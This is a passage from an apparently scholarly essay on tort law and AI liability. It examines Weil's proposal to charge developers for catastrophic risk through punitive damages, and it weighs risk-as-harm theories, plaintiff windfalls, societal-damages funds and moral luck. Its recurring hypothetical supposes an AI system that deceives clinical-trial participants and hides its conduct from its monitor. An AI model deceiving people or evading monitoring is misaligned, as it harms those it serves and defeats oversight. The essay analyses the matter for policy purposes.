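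The trial participants can show that they were wronged, since the company's system deceived them and made them ill. The catastrophe would have been a different wrong, mostly to different people. Similarly, Hugging Face could have claimed for the intrusion into its own systems, but on this view it could not have claimed for what OpenAI's models might have done to others. Weil can reply that the extra money was never meant as repair, because he calls it punitive. But he then has to explain why a plaintiff may punish a defendant for endangering strangers.

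### What a plaintiff may punish

Colby (2008), in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, argues that a plaintiff may not collect punitive damages for harm done to other people. In that case, Mayola Williams sued Philip Morris over the death of her husband, who had smoked its cigarettes for years. Her lawyer urged the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon whom the company had harmed, and the jury awarded her $79.5 million in punitive damages. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Constitution does not let a state use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit.

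Colby thinks the result was right but that the Court explained it badly. His own explanation depends on the difference between a crime, a wrong to society, and a tort, a wrong to an individual. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has committed a crime but no tort. In the nineteenth century, defendants complained that punitive damages could punish them a second time for an act the state had already prosecuted. The prevailing view in the courts was that the criminal sentence punished the wrong to the public and the damages punished the separate wrong to the victim.

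Courts cannot give that answer if they let a plaintiff punish the wrong to the public as well. The defendant would then face what amounts to a criminal penalty without proof beyond reasonable doubt, the right not to incriminate itself or protection against a second punishment. Colby concludes that punitive damages must punish only the wrong to the plaintiff. On that view, a jury could punish the company in Weil's example for its treatment of the trial participants, but not for creating a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, because endangering everybody is a wrong to the public.

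Zipursky's account would also conflict with Weil's proposal. In *A Theory of Punitive Damages* (2005), he argued that punitive damages partly serve to vindicate what he calls the plaintiff's right to be punitive. Victims of ordinary carelessness may demand compensation, but only those whom the defendant wronged wilfully or maliciously may also demand punishment. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but on Zipursky's account someone injured by a careful developer would have no right to punish it. Even a victim with that right would be responding to how the defendant treated her, so the number of other people it endangered should not determine how much she can demand.

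*Punishment is Necessary for Torts to be Recognized as Wrongs* also criticises Goldberg and Zipursky, but from the other direction. It argues that if they are right that torts are wrongs rather than losses, they need a better reason for not making punishment integral to tort law. But even if every tort case called for punishment, the punishment would be for the tort, and a catastrophe that never happened is not a tort.

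The Supreme Court's decision in *Williams* partly supports Weil. The Court said that a jury may award more when the defendant's conduct "posed a grave risk" to the public, even if nobody else came to harm, because this makes the conduct more reprehensible. Colby thinks this fits poorly with the rest of the decision, but it makes some sense, because a company that knowingly risks everyone's lives has shown particular contempt for the people it does injure. That contempt could justify a larger award to the trial participants, but not one calculated by multiplying 0.2% by a trillion dollars, because that figure measures the danger to the public rather than how badly the company treated the participants.

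Colby also accepts that states may create a non-punitive category of damages, on top of compensation, that makes a defendant bear the full cost of its conduct. If Weil's charge is a price rather than a punishment, as the formula suggests, Colby's constitutional argument does not rule it out. Goldberg would still object, because he denies that tort law can be justified as a form of public regulation. But a legislature could accept that the charge is regulation and still collect it through lawsuits.

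The objection therefore fails if it means that an AI developer owes nothing for a catastrophe it merely risked. Even if no individual has a private claim to the money, the state might have a public one. Scheuerman herself points out that the crime of reckless endangerment requires no injury, and she would leave the risks she discusses to regulators. The objection succeeds only as a narrower claim about what injured people can demand on their own behalf. The trial participants are owed $100,000 each, something for their own risk and fear, and, if the company treated them maliciously or recklessly, a punishment that fits that treatment. The rest of the $20 million would neither repair the wrong they suffered nor punish the company for it, so giving it to them requires some other reason.

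## Whether imposing a risk wrongs people who are never hurt

Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe uses this example to separate whether Beth wronged Adam from whether she harmed him. If she wronged him without harming him, an AI developer that risks the public's lives may have wronged many people who were never injured. Theorists who say there is no tort without an injury would then be wrong to require one.

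The main reason to think Beth wronged Adam is that she had to decide whether to drive before anyone could know how the journey would end. She knew only that she was drunk and that there would be people on the road. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, criticizes legal theorists for treating imposing a risk and imposing a harm as different kinds of conduct, when they are the same conduct seen from different points in time. If Fried is right, any wrong Beth did was complete by the time she reached Adam, and missing him by a few inches did not undo it.

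People who accept this still disagree about what the wrong consists of.

### Risk as a harm

Finkelstein, who gave the airline example, accepts that a wrong requires a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), she argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm because it sets back a person's legitimate interests whether or not an injury follows.

But it is hard to say how the risk made Adam worse off. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) describes two common answers: risk frustrates people's preferences, or it sets back their interest in autonomy. *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou) defends a version of the first, while admitting that it is widely unpopular. Adam would surely have preferred not to be in danger, so Beth frustrated his preference even though he knew nothing about the risk. Applied to AI, this account has the odd implication that releasing a new system would not harm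 an enthusiast who gladly accepts its risk, but would harm a worried neighbour who faces the same danger.

Rowe raises a more basic difficulty for the view that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose Beth points a revolver at Adam, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers is loaded, and pulls the trigger. The one-in-six chance is a fact about Beth's evidence, and her belief cannot set back Adam's interests. That seems right, and it counts against calling the risk a harm. But Beth still treated Adam appallingly, so it remains just as plausible that she wronged him.

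The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on people reduces their autonomy by taking away safe options, even if they never notice, much as a trap does when someone sets it on a path. A walker who happens to take another route is unhurt, but has lost the option of taking the first path safely. Adar and Perry give the more everyday example of people who refuse to wear masks during a pandemic, which makes it harder for others to attend public gatherings.

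Oberdiek's account suits AI well in one respect, because nobody can move out of reach of a global AI catastrophe, whereas Adam could have stayed at home. But no walk home is perfectly safe, so Beth took away a safe option only if she raised the danger above some threshold. The risk that an AI system adds to any one person's life may be tiny. Weil told Filan in an interview that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the $1 trillion catastrophe in his clinical trial example is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. A 0.2% chance of it amounts to 200 expected deaths, or a one-in-40-million chance of death for each of eight billion people, which leaves everything they might do almost exactly as safe as before.

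*Infliction of Precarity* (Al-Obaidi 2026) proposes a new tort for certain unjustified risks that leave a person, or a class of people, persistently more vulnerable to harm. The injury would be to their dignity, specifically their interest in keeping their capabilities and opportunities intact. The tort fits people who live beside a badly run chemical plant better than it fits Adam, who was in danger for about a second. An AI system that stays in use for months might meet the persistence requirement, but a one-in-40-million risk would be a weak example of heightened vulnerability.

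### Negligence as a wrong between two people

In *Negligence Without Harm*, Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry avoid these problems by not requiring a harm. They would make it a tort to expose someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, whether or not injury followed. (Ronen Perry is not the Stephen Perry who argued that risk reflects ignorance.)

Adar and Perry argue that existing negligence law is incoherent. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused harm. Adar and Perry ask why the resulting harm would be wrongful if the breach itself was not. If the breach was wrongful, the plaintiff had a complaint before anyone got hurt. Trespass, libel and breach of contract already work this way. A landowner, for example, can sue a trespasser who has damaged nothing. Simons (1992), in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law*, similarly treats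 avoiding faulty conduct as the primary duty and payment for risk as one possible response to a breach.

Goldberg and Zipursky can answer the charge of incoherence, though, because they define the duty as a duty not to injure people carelessly. Beth missed, so she did not breach that duty. The disagreement is then about which duty people owe each other, and the structure of the existing tort will not settle it.

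Adar and Perry's argument from fairness does address that. They hold that a negligent person breaches a duty owed to someone in particular, takes more freedom than an equal is entitled to, and threatens interests as important as life and health. All of this was true of Beth's treatment of Adam, whether or not he knew. They accept that if a careless builder's roof tile falls and breaks a passer-by's nose, the passer-by has an additional claim against the builder, for repair. The argument from fairness seems the most persuasive part of their case. If Adam later saw a recording of the near miss, he could reasonably resent Beth in particular, and it would be strange to tell him that she had done nothing to him.

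Adar and Perry's economic argument builds on Goldberg and Zipursky's point that deterrence gives no reason to wait for an injury. A court that knows a $50 precaution would remove $100 of expected harm could order the defendant to take it. Adar and Perry reply that Easterbrook's complaint about paying twice does not apply under a correctly applied negligence rule, because a defendant that took the precaution would owe nothing either way. They concede that double payment would cause excessive caution under strict liability.

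Adar and Perry also reject the idea that people may be careless so long as they pay for any harm they do. Ronen Avraham, reviewing their article for Jotwell, pointed out that scholars who care mainly about efficiency accept it. Treating Weil's charge as a price fits the efficiency view, but under Adar and Perry's fairness argument, the developer had no right to take the risk.

That argument does not show how much the developer should pay. Adar and Perry suggest several remedies, including orders to take precautions, token damages that acknowledge the wrong, and an award of whatever the defendant saved by being careless. If the company in the clinical trial skipped $50 million worth of testing, it would owe $50 million under the last remedy. Adar and Perry would also allow punitive damages, but only for outrageous conduct, which would keep a version of the threshold that Weil wants to remove.

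They also discuss "risk-based damages" equal to the expected harm, which come closest to Weil's charge. They are cautious about these, partly because a court would have no actual injury to check its estimate against. They also say such damages would mainly deter, and would neither compensate anyone nor satisfy retribution. So even if the company wronged everyone on Earth, their reason for charging it $2 billion rather than $1 would be economic.

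### Making people pay for risk itself

David McCarthy (1996), in *Liability and risk*, argued that whether someone imposed a risk is central to whether they are liable and for how much. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defended the underlying claim that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He does not think rights are absolute. Someone who will die without a drug may take a little from a neighbour who is away on holiday and has plenty, but must compensate the neighbour afterwards. Likewise, he thinks people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when they were justified in imposing it.

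He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Paying $10 to someone exposed to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 would therefore leave them as well off in expectation as before. But nobody compensates Adam in this way, and if the theory implied that courts had been ignoring millions of such debts, that would be a serious objection to it.

According to Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, McCarthy answers that a guarantee can also compensate for a risk. If Beth must fully compensate Adam for any injury she causes him, his prospects are no worse, and the guarantee has compensated him even if he never collects any money. Handfield and Pisciotta also discuss a case of McCarthy's in which a guarantee is not enough. Scientists at a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises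 her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum could make up for her death if she developed it, but she might have accepted the small risk for a payment, so the scientists could compensate her by paying her that amount now.

An uninsurable catastrophe is like Jones's cancer in this respect. A developer with $50 billion can back only 5% of a guarantee against $1 trillion of harm, and none of it if the courts have stopped working. McCarthy's theory therefore implies that the developer still owes for the other 95% of the risk, or $1.9 billion in Weil's example. This is a better moral argument for something like Weil's charge than the claim that risk is a harm. It explains why an insured driver can owe nothing after a near miss while an AI developer may owe a lot, and it applies even to a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

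However, it establishes a debt of about 24 cents to each person on Earth, which every developer that ran such a risk would owe whether or not anything went wrong. A near miss might be evidence that the developer ran the risk, but it would not be the reason for paying. Delivering the payments would also probably cost more than they were worth.

Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, proposed instead that people who create unreasonable risks pay the expected cost of the harm into a fund that compensates anyone injured by that kind of activity. Handfield and Pisciotta illustrate a similar rule with ten drivers, each of whom imposes a 5% chance of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is therefore liable for $10 per person, or $90. The ten drivers together owe $900, the cost of the expected four and a half injuries.

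A pooled fund works for driving because accidents happen often enough for payments and claims to balance. If ten AI developers each paid $2 billion, the fund would hold $20 billion, or 2% of the cost of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and probably nobody would ever claim on it. The money could go towards safety research, as Weil and Trout both suggest, but it would then pay for prevention rather than compensate the people at risk.

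### Whether there was any risk

Stephen Perry's argument that risk reflects ignorance threatens all of these accounts. Handfield and Pisciotta explain it using Russian roulette. A man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at somebody and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. The chance of death seemed to be one in six, but the gun could not have fired because of where the bullet already was. If the world is deterministic, meaning that earlier events fix everything that happens later, then whenever a risk comes to nothing, the harm could not have happened.

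Even an objective probability, in the sense of how often such trigger pulls kill someone, depends on which trigger pulls one counts. One in six kills someone overall, but none does when the bullet is in a harmless position. Perry thinks people generally use the narrowest group for which they have reliable figures, so the risk they report will change as they learn more. Whether the man harmed his victim should not depend on how much science has discovered. Adler (2003) likewise concluded in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in this statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

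According to an essay in *Lex Loci 2013* (2013) on her theory, Finkelstein replies that Perry's argument matters only if injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation. She therefore still needs an independent reason to count risk as a harm.

Handfield and Pisciotta have a better answer. They agree that risk is not a harm, but hold that an act can be wrong without causing harm. They argue that whether an act was wrong depends on the evidence available to the person who did it. Nobody would stop blaming the man with the revolver after learning where the bullet was, because he did not know that when he pulled the trigger. He also could not excuse himself by saying he had assumed the gun was empty, because he should be judged by the estimate he could reasonably have been expected to make.

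Weil also wants the jury to judge the risk by what the developer should have believed at deployment because, as he told Filan, the risk of a worse harm is in some sense zero in hindsight. He would let jurors consider how the system failed, since that might reveal what the developer knew or should have known, but he warned that they should not read too much into it, because the developer did not know the system would fail that way.

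This answers Perry and also makes testing important. When a developer releases a model, it may already be settled whether the model would deceive its operators in a given situation, and a better test might have revealed the answer. What the developer should have believed therefore depends partly on which tests it should have run. Weil said that if a company was not confident in a system's safety and better tools for examining it were on the way, he would want the company to wait six months.

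Everyone who knows that one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded will agree on the odds, but the evidence about AI is much less clear, and experts disagree deeply about the chance of catastrophe. Weil expects each side to call its own experts and the jury to choose between them. Suppose their estimates for the clinical trial system ranged from 0.02% to 2%. Even at the lowest estimate, the expected harm is $200 million, so if a $100 million precaution would have removed the danger, all the experts should agree that it was unreasonable to skip it. But they would still disagree by a factor of 100 about the size of the charge. A good deal of disagreement can therefore leave intact the claim that the developer did wrong while undermining any calculation of what it owes.

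### Everyday risks and consent

If imposing a risk is a wrong, almost everyone seems to do wrong every day. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* quotes a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, one with no accidents in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes. Fried warns that banning any conduct that might lead to serious harm would prohibit virtually everything people do.

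Adar and Perry reply that imposing a risk wrongs someone only if the risk is unreasonable, and that the legal standard of reasonable care already permits the risks of ordinary life. But Fried also complains that theorists who reject cost-benefit analysis rarely offer another way to decide which risks are reasonable. If Adar and Perry have to use cost-benefit analysis themselves, their account can explain why an unreasonable risk wrongs someone, but not what makes it unreasonable.

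McCarthy holds that even a tiny risk infringes a right, but that the smaller the risk, the less good it takes to justify it. For example, someone out for a Sunday drive may expose Jones, whose house is beside the route, to a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, and the driver's pleasure is enough to justify it. Speeding ordinarily needs a better reason, such as taking a critically injured person to hospital. Most people would still object if the driver got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun, although the risk is the same. McCarthy suggests that they are reacting to the shooter's intentions. A developer that releases a risky model resembles the Sunday driver more than the shooter, because it does not want a catastrophe.

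Drivers, however, impose similar risks on one another, while most of the people an AI developer endangers impose no comparable risk on the developer. This difference is important because some tort theorists define negligence as imposing a risk that the other person does not impose in return.

The public has not agreed to the risk from AI. Someone who boards a plane arguably accepts the ordinary dangers of flying, but people do not accept the danger from AI merely by being alive. A company's customers might consent when they sign up, though Weil is concerned with everyone else. According to McCarthy, consent would make the risk permissible, but a person need not seek it when doing so would be unduly onerous, as it often is when a risk is spread thinly over a huge number of people. No developer could ask eight billion people for permission. The lack of consent therefore does not prove that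 the developer acted wrongly, but it does mean that the benefits must justify the risk.

The benefits of an AI system might justify the risk it imposes. In Weil's example, each person's share of the risk is worth about 25 cents, and many people would pay more than that for a useful new drug or a capable AI assistant. But this compares the risky system with no system at all. The benefits do not justify any risk that the developer could have avoided while still providing them. If the developer could not have provided them more safely and they were large, Adar and Perry would say it had wronged nobody. McCarthy could also find the release permissible, but he might still want the developer to pay, like the person who took the neighbour's drug.

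### Very small wrongs to very many people

A wrong can also be spread across so many people that none of them has much of a complaint. McCarthy says that driving past someone, which imposes perhaps a one-in-ten-million risk of death on them, seems to have little moral significance. The clinical trial company imposed a quarter of that risk on each person.

McCarthy tests the idea that only high risks infringe anyone's rights. In his example, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. A rule against high risks alone could forbid the pond and allow the river, even though using the river can be expected to kill someone. McCarthy infers that the million small complaints somehow combine into a stronger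 objection, although he admits that philosophers have no settled account of how rights add up. The 200 expected deaths in Weil's example are far worse than either of Smith's options.

This is a powerful reason for someone to stop Smith, but it does not give any one of the million people a powerful claim against him. At $10 million a life, each person's share of the risk is worth $10. Fried raises the related problem that a careless person usually endangers nobody in particular, so the victim can be identified only afterward. Human extinction is an exception, because it would kill everyone alive. But many of the catastrophes that worry Weil, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, would kill only some people, and nobody could say beforehand which ones.

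Adar and Perry address the large number of possible claimants through the choice of remedy. If the danger is continuing, a single court order can protect everyone. If the defendant can still reduce the risk, they suggest that a court might instead award modest punitive damages to one claimant, to push the defendant to reduce it. That would spare the courts eight billion claims for 25 cents each, but one person would collect an award for a wrong done to everyone.

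## Paying one plaintiff for a risk imposed on everyone

In Weil's clinical trial example, each of the hundred participants who fell ill would receive $100,000 for the illness and another $20 million for the risk imposed on everyone. The $2 billion of expected harm, spread over about 8.2 billion people, comes to about 24 cents per person. The hundred participants together bore about $24 of that expected harm but would collect all $2 billion, so each would receive the shares of about 82 million people.

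The payment also depends on facts unrelated to the person who receives it. A sole victim would receive the whole $2 billion for the same illness, or $20 billion if the court also divided that amount by a 10% chance of a near miss.

Critics who call the payment a windfall may mean that the plaintiff does not deserve the money, that everyone else who faced the danger gets nothing, or that a private person gets to use the state's power to punish. The developer can make only the last of these complaints on its own behalf.

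### What the plaintiffs deserve

Goldberg (2004), in *Tort Law for Federalists (and the Rest of Us)*, discusses a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. Its customer Mr Campbell caused a car accident, and State Farm refused to settle with the victim for the sum Campbell's policy covered. The resulting judgment exceeded the Campbells' cover by more than $135,000, and they nearly lost their home. They sued State Farm, and a Utah jury that had heard about the company's practices across the country awarded them $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court struck the award down as excessive in 2003.

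Goldberg thinks the jury was asked the wrong question. An award that would frighten insurers into behaving better might run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The Campbells could fairly demand perhaps $100,000, or even $1 million, for State Farm's deliberate mistreatment of them, but certainly not $100 million. In the clinical trial, too, the award needed for deterrence differs from what the plaintiff can fairly demand. A participant could reasonably demand something extra because the company's system deceived her. If the chance of catastrophe had been 0.02% instead of 0.2%, Weil's award would drop from $20 million to $2 million, though her grievance would be the same.

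Murphy (1998), in *Superbifurcation*, points out that American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers, so a punitive award partly makes up for a cost the defendant caused, and that part is not really a windfall. But a participant who gave her lawyer a third of her compensation would be only about $33,000 short, which accounts for very little of the $20 million. The payment is hard to justify even in ordinary cases. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* calls it "a small scandal" that the most widely accepted rationales for punitive damages do not explain why plaintiffs may keep any of them.

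Still, an undeserved gain does not necessarily wrong anybody. People keep lottery winnings and inheritances they did nothing to earn. If the developer owes $2 billion, the recipients' undeserved luck does not excuse it from paying, just as a borrower must repay a bank even if the bank's shareholders are already rich.

A better reason to worry about the gain is its effect on behaviour. Sharkey's *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003) cites research suggesting that windfalls encourage needless lawsuits and give potential victims less reason to protect themselves. Many people would accept $100,000 worth of illness for $20 million, and a few might deliberately seek a minor injury from an AI system.

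### Everyone else who faced the risk

On Goldberg and Zipursky's view, nobody outside the trial has a claim for the participants to take. On McCarthy's view, more than eight billion people are each owed a small amount, and the participants would collect and keep all of it. The objection is therefore awkward for anyone who defends the charge by saying that the developer wronged the public. Deterrence theorists can dismiss it more easily because they never claimed that the money belonged to the public.

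Weil told Filan that lawsuits work well when harm is concentrated, as when a driver hits somebody, but acknowledged that they would not necessarily work for everyone harmed by a driver's pollution. The harm from an AI catastrophe might be concentrated, but the charge is for the risk of a catastrophe, and that risk is spread at least as widely as the harm from a driver's pollution.

### A prosecutor with a financial stake

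Martin Redish and Andrew Mathews developed a constitutional version of the complaint about the power to punish in *Why Punitive Damages Are Unconstitutional* (2004). As Goldberg summarises it, they argue that modern punitive damages are a form of public regulation, and that due process does not allow private parties with an immediate financial interest in the outcome to impose regulation in the public's name. Goldberg himself suggests a milder test, under which a court may strike down an award if the only justification for it, or for its size, is that it serves public goals such as deterrence. Weil's charge seems to fail even that test, since its size is based on the danger to the public.

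The moral worry does not depend on the US Constitution. Murphy quotes a 1931 article by Clarence Morris, who compared the plaintiff in a punitive damages case to a prosecutor whose pay depends on how many convictions he wins. Murphy also describes a criminal case against the Klayminc family, who had agreed to stop infringing Louis Vuitton's trademark but continued. A judge appointed Vuitton's lawyers to prosecute them for criminal contempt, and Sol Klayminc was sentenced to five years in prison. In 1987 the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the prosecutors represented an interested party. A government lawyer with the same conflict of interest could have gone to prison for up to two years.

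Weil's formula would give plaintiffs an unusually large stake in the jury's estimate of the risk. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, the award would grow by $1 billion for every tenth of a percentage point that a plaintiff's expert adds to the probability. Lawyers working for a third of the proceeds would get $333 million of that.

The developer would gain just as much from a low number and would call its own experts. But defendants in criminal trials also have every reason to fight, and few people would conclude from this that prosecutors may work on commission. A prosecutor decides whether to bring a case, when to drop it, and what to argue in court. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, and it was entitled to make that choice on its own behalf. Under Weil's scheme, the same choice could have decided whether OpenAI paid for any danger its models had posed to everyone else.

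Marc Galanter and David Luban defend punitive damages by replying that criminal safeguards exist because governments can use prosecutions to destroy their political enemies, which an ordinary plaintiff cannot do. Zipursky answers, in a passage that Colby quotes, that if plaintiffs act as the state's delegates, the state is still using its power, only "in a decentralized way". Zipursky seems right, because a developer ordered to pay $2 billion for endangering the public has the same reason to want a disinterested accuser whether a prosecutor or a patient brought the case.

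### Rewarding people who bring cases

Deterrence theorists have traditionally cared little about who gets the money. Sharkey quotes Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, who wrote in 1972 that payment to the plaintiff is "from an economic standpoint, a detail". He was discussing compensatory damages, but the point applies equally to punitive damages.

If so, the windfall objection doesn't change how much the developer owes, and a court could pay the plaintiffs less. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che analyzed this kind of "decoupling", in which the plaintiff receives a different amount from what the defendant pays. Raising the defendant's payment makes defendants more careful. Lowering the plaintiff's award means that fewer people sue, which makes defendants less careful. A court can set the two amounts so that defendants take as much care as before and society spends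 less on lawsuits.

Weil's scheme has less room for this saving, because it already relies on rare cases. If a 10% chance of a near miss leads to an award of $20 billion, and lower rewards mean that only half of such cases reach a verdict, the award has to rise to $40 billion to have the same effect. A developer with $50 billion could barely pay that, and it could not pay the required award if fewer than four in ten near misses reached a verdict.

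So the plaintiffs may need some reward, as in American antitrust law. According to Carrington (2003), Congress concluded that it would have to rely mainly on private lawyers to enforce the antitrust laws, and it offered them a bounty by letting successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Carrington adds that private plaintiffs and their lawyers are very hard to influence or intimidate. This is an advantage when the defendant is a powerful AI company whose success the government may want. Mabry quotes a 1985 Maine decision that defended punitive damages as an incentive for private enforcement of society's rules.

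The argument supports a reward big enough to bring the evidence to court, which may be far less than $20 million each. The trial participants already know they are ill, and have $10 million in claims between them. They may be unable to afford proof that the system hid its conduct from its monitor, and expert evidence about what else such a system might have done. If that cost $30 million, no sensible lawyer would spend it on a $10 million claim. A reward of $50 million, shared among the participants and their lawyers, would make the case worth bringing and still leave $1.95 billion for somebody else. It would also make sense to reward the company's own employees, who may know more about a hidden danger than anyone it injures, but Weil's scheme pays them nothing unless they are injured too.

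### Sending the money elsewhere

Sharkey argued that large punitive awards often include hidden compensation for people whom the defendant harmed but who are not in court. She proposed separating out this money as "societal damages". Some of it would go to identifiable victims. Where the harm was too diffuse for that, it would go into a fund related to the type of wrong. Several states already have statutes that divert part of punitive awards to the state or to special funds.

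The Ohio Supreme Court did something similar without a statute in 2002. A health insurer had cut off medical payments for a woman who later died of cancer. The court upheld a reduced punitive award of $30 million on condition that the plaintiff accept $10 million of it. After lawyers' fees, the rest went to a cancer research fund that the court set up.

Sharkey's theory fits Weil's charge only loosely, because it concerns compensation for real losses, and a catastrophe that never happened caused none. Societal damages could cover the real costs of a near miss to outsiders, such as what other companies spend to check their systems after an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. They could not amount to $2 billion merely because a catastrophe would have been expensive. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) later presented such funds as a response to the use of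 private lawsuits for public deterrence, which is closer to Weil's aim.

Part of the award could also go to the AI safety fund that Weil proposed. If the fund took 95% of the award in the clinical trial, it would receive $1.9 billion and each participant would receive $1 million. This answers the complaint on behalf of everyone else fairly well, because if the research made AI safer, it would benefit roughly the same people who had borne the risk, though nobody would get a cheque for 24 cents. The jury might also set a more accurate award. Murphy suggests that jurors may hold back when the money will enrich someone they have already compensated, and might award more if it went to the state.

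But the plaintiffs would still control the case and could settle it. Suppose the entire $2 billion went to the fund. A company that expected to lose would rather pay the participants $500 million than pay $2.01 billion after a verdict, and the participants would rather have $5 million each than $100,000. They would settle, and the participants would still get a windfall. The fund would get nothing, and the company would pay about a quarter of what it owed. Murphy concedes that his own plan for redirecting punitive damages has this weakness, though he expects the plan to shrink such windfalls and generally welcomes more settlements. The weakness is serious for a charge meant to make developers pay for the whole risk. A legislature could fix it by letting a public official pursue the charge after the injured people had settled.

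### Whether the charge becomes a public fine

An official who seeks $2 billion from a company for endangering the public, to be paid into a public fund, appears to be seeking a fine. American law partly recognises this. *Should the Recent Timbs and Dobbs Decisions Revive Interest* (Hines, 2024) discusses a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to apply the constitutional ban on excessive fines to punitive damages. The government had not brought that lawsuit and had no right to any of the money. If the government sues or has a right to some of the money, the Court's reason for not applying the ban no longer applies.

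Public officials can have a stake in the outcome too. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that public enforcers often pursue large awards for self-interested reasons, especially when their agency can keep some of the proceeds. An AI safety agency funded by the awards it won would have much the same conflict of interest as a plaintiff's lawyer. The officials who decide whether to bring the charge should therefore have no say in spending the money.

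Murphy's "superbifurcation" plan comes close to this. The injured person would prove that the defendant's conduct deserved punishment, and would receive reasonable lawyers' fees for doing so. A state prosecutor would then decide whether to seek punitive damages, in a single action covering the defendant's whole course of conduct. The jury could not award more than the prosecutor requested, and the state would keep the money. In the clinical trial, this would stop a second group of patients from collecting another $2 billion from the company for the same deployment. The workload would probably be manageable, since 40 of 45 large American counties had ten or fewer punitive jury awards in a year of trials.

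This removes an accuser who stands to gain financially, but the developer still faces punishment without the other protections of a criminal trial. Markel's proposal for retributive damages is a compromise. Most of the award would go to the state, the plaintiff would receive a modest fixed sum, and the defendant would have safeguards partway between those of civil and criminal law. The state would also have to credit the payment against any later criminal penalty for the same misconduct.

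Stronger safeguards would affect how much the developer pays as well as how fair the trial is. Suppose the prosecutor had to prove the probability of catastrophe beyond reasonable doubt, the standard that Colorado, as Colby notes, applies to punitive damages. Credible estimates range from 0.02% to 2%, so the prosecutor could prove at most about 0.02%, which gives a charge of $200 million. If the true probability was 0.2%, the developer would pay a tenth of the expected harm, which is too little for deterrence. Charging the full $2 billion would mean relying on a best guess of the probability, which is acceptable for a tax or a fee but much harder to defend for a punishment.

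## Moral luck and what a developer deserves

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, run the same tests on identical AI systems and then deploy them. Both know their system has a 0.2% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and that nothing they stand to gain justifies the risk. Alder's system causes the catastrophe. Birch's system hurts no one, and Birch retires it after a year. If a company can deserve punishment, a retributivist has to decide whether Alder deserves more punishment than Birch, and whether Birch deserves any.

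It seems unfair to blame anyone for what they could not control, and once the systems were running, neither company could control whose would fail. Yet it is hard to believe that Alder, after a disaster on that scale, deserves no more blame than a company that harmed nobody. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck.

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976. His best-known example is a loosely historical Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great painter. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, even though success depended partly on luck. He also described "agent-regret", the regret a driver who has killed someone feels about having caused the death. A bystander may be just as sorry that the person died but does not feel this kind of regret.

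Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, replied to Williams and framed the problem as a conflict between two common beliefs. Two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and the brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in his path. Most people judge that driver more harshly, although they also believe that nobody is to blame for what lies outside their control. Nagel warned that anyone who applied the belief about control consistently could judge people for very little, because luck also affects the situations people face, the characters they have and the causes of their choices.

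### The case that outcomes do not change desert

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, intending to kill him. Dee hits and Dum misses. They are equally wicked, try equally hard, and put their victims in equal danger. Dee's act may be worse because of its result, but Lewis points out that the state punishes the agent and not the act. The same reasoning applies to Alder and Birch, since the two companies do not differ in what they knew, chose or did.

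Why, then, does Alder seem so much worse? Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, think that people confuse several different judgements. In their example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light, and Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian's drive certainly had a worse outcome, but judging an outcome worse doesn't require blaming anyone, just as we can judge an earthquake that kills thousands to be worse than one that kills a few.

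Brian did kill someone, and Arnold did not. Enoch and Marmor reply that people are not responsible for an action under every true description of it. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but few people would hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths. So the fact that "killing" describes what Brian did does not show, without further argument, that he deserves more blame than Arnold.

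Michael Zimmerman drew a related distinction between how many things a person is responsible for and how blameworthy the person is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he holds that a successful murderer can be responsible for a death while someone who tries and fails is not, although both are equally to blame. On his view, Alder is responsible for a catastrophe and Birch is not, but they are equally blameworthy.

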